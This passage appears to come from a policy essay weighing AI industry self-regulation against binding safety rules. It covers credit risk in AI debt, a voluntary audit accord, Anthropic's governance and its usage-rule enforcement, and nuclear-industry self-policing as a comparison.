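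Debt does matter if the fear is a crash. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* distinguishes an AI bubble in share prices, which would mostly hurt shareholders, from a more dangerous one in credit, where one default leads to the next. A Nikkei study quoted by OSnews estimates the hidden debt of America's technology giants at $1.65 trillion. That debt resembles 2008 more closely than the accord does, but binding rules on model safety would not address it.

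Supporters of self-regulation have better arguments than the one about bankers' salaries. The companies know their models months before any official sees them, and safety tests written into law today might be useless in two years. Voluntary audits can begin at once and show which tests should become law. According to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), Trump argues that unfettered development keeps America ahead of China and helps its economy. That is a reason for speed more than for trusting companies, and it is somewhat weaker if a serious accident would set the whole industry back.

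A company can also bind itself with more than promises. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to weigh shareholders' interests against the public benefit, and a trust, whose members have no financial stake, that can choose most of the board. The temptation remains, though, because the better Anthropic enforces its usage rules, the more paying customers it stands to lose. Nolan reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking those rules. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing the figure.

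The best counterexample to "as a rule ends in catastrophe" comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and grade plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits it with a large improvement in safety. Operators had reason to police each other because another meltdown anywhere could have put them all out of business, and a poor grade could raise a plant's insurance costs. A government regulator that could shut down reactors also backed their efforts.

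The September 2026 accord has no such regulator. Its external auditors could help, but if the companies choose and pay them, they will be in much the same position as the rating agencies that, before 2008, took fees from banks and gave top ratings to the bad mortgage securities those banks sold. The American government showed in June that it can stop the sale of a model, but four members of Congress then had to ask the Department of Commerce what legal basis it had and what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back on sale.
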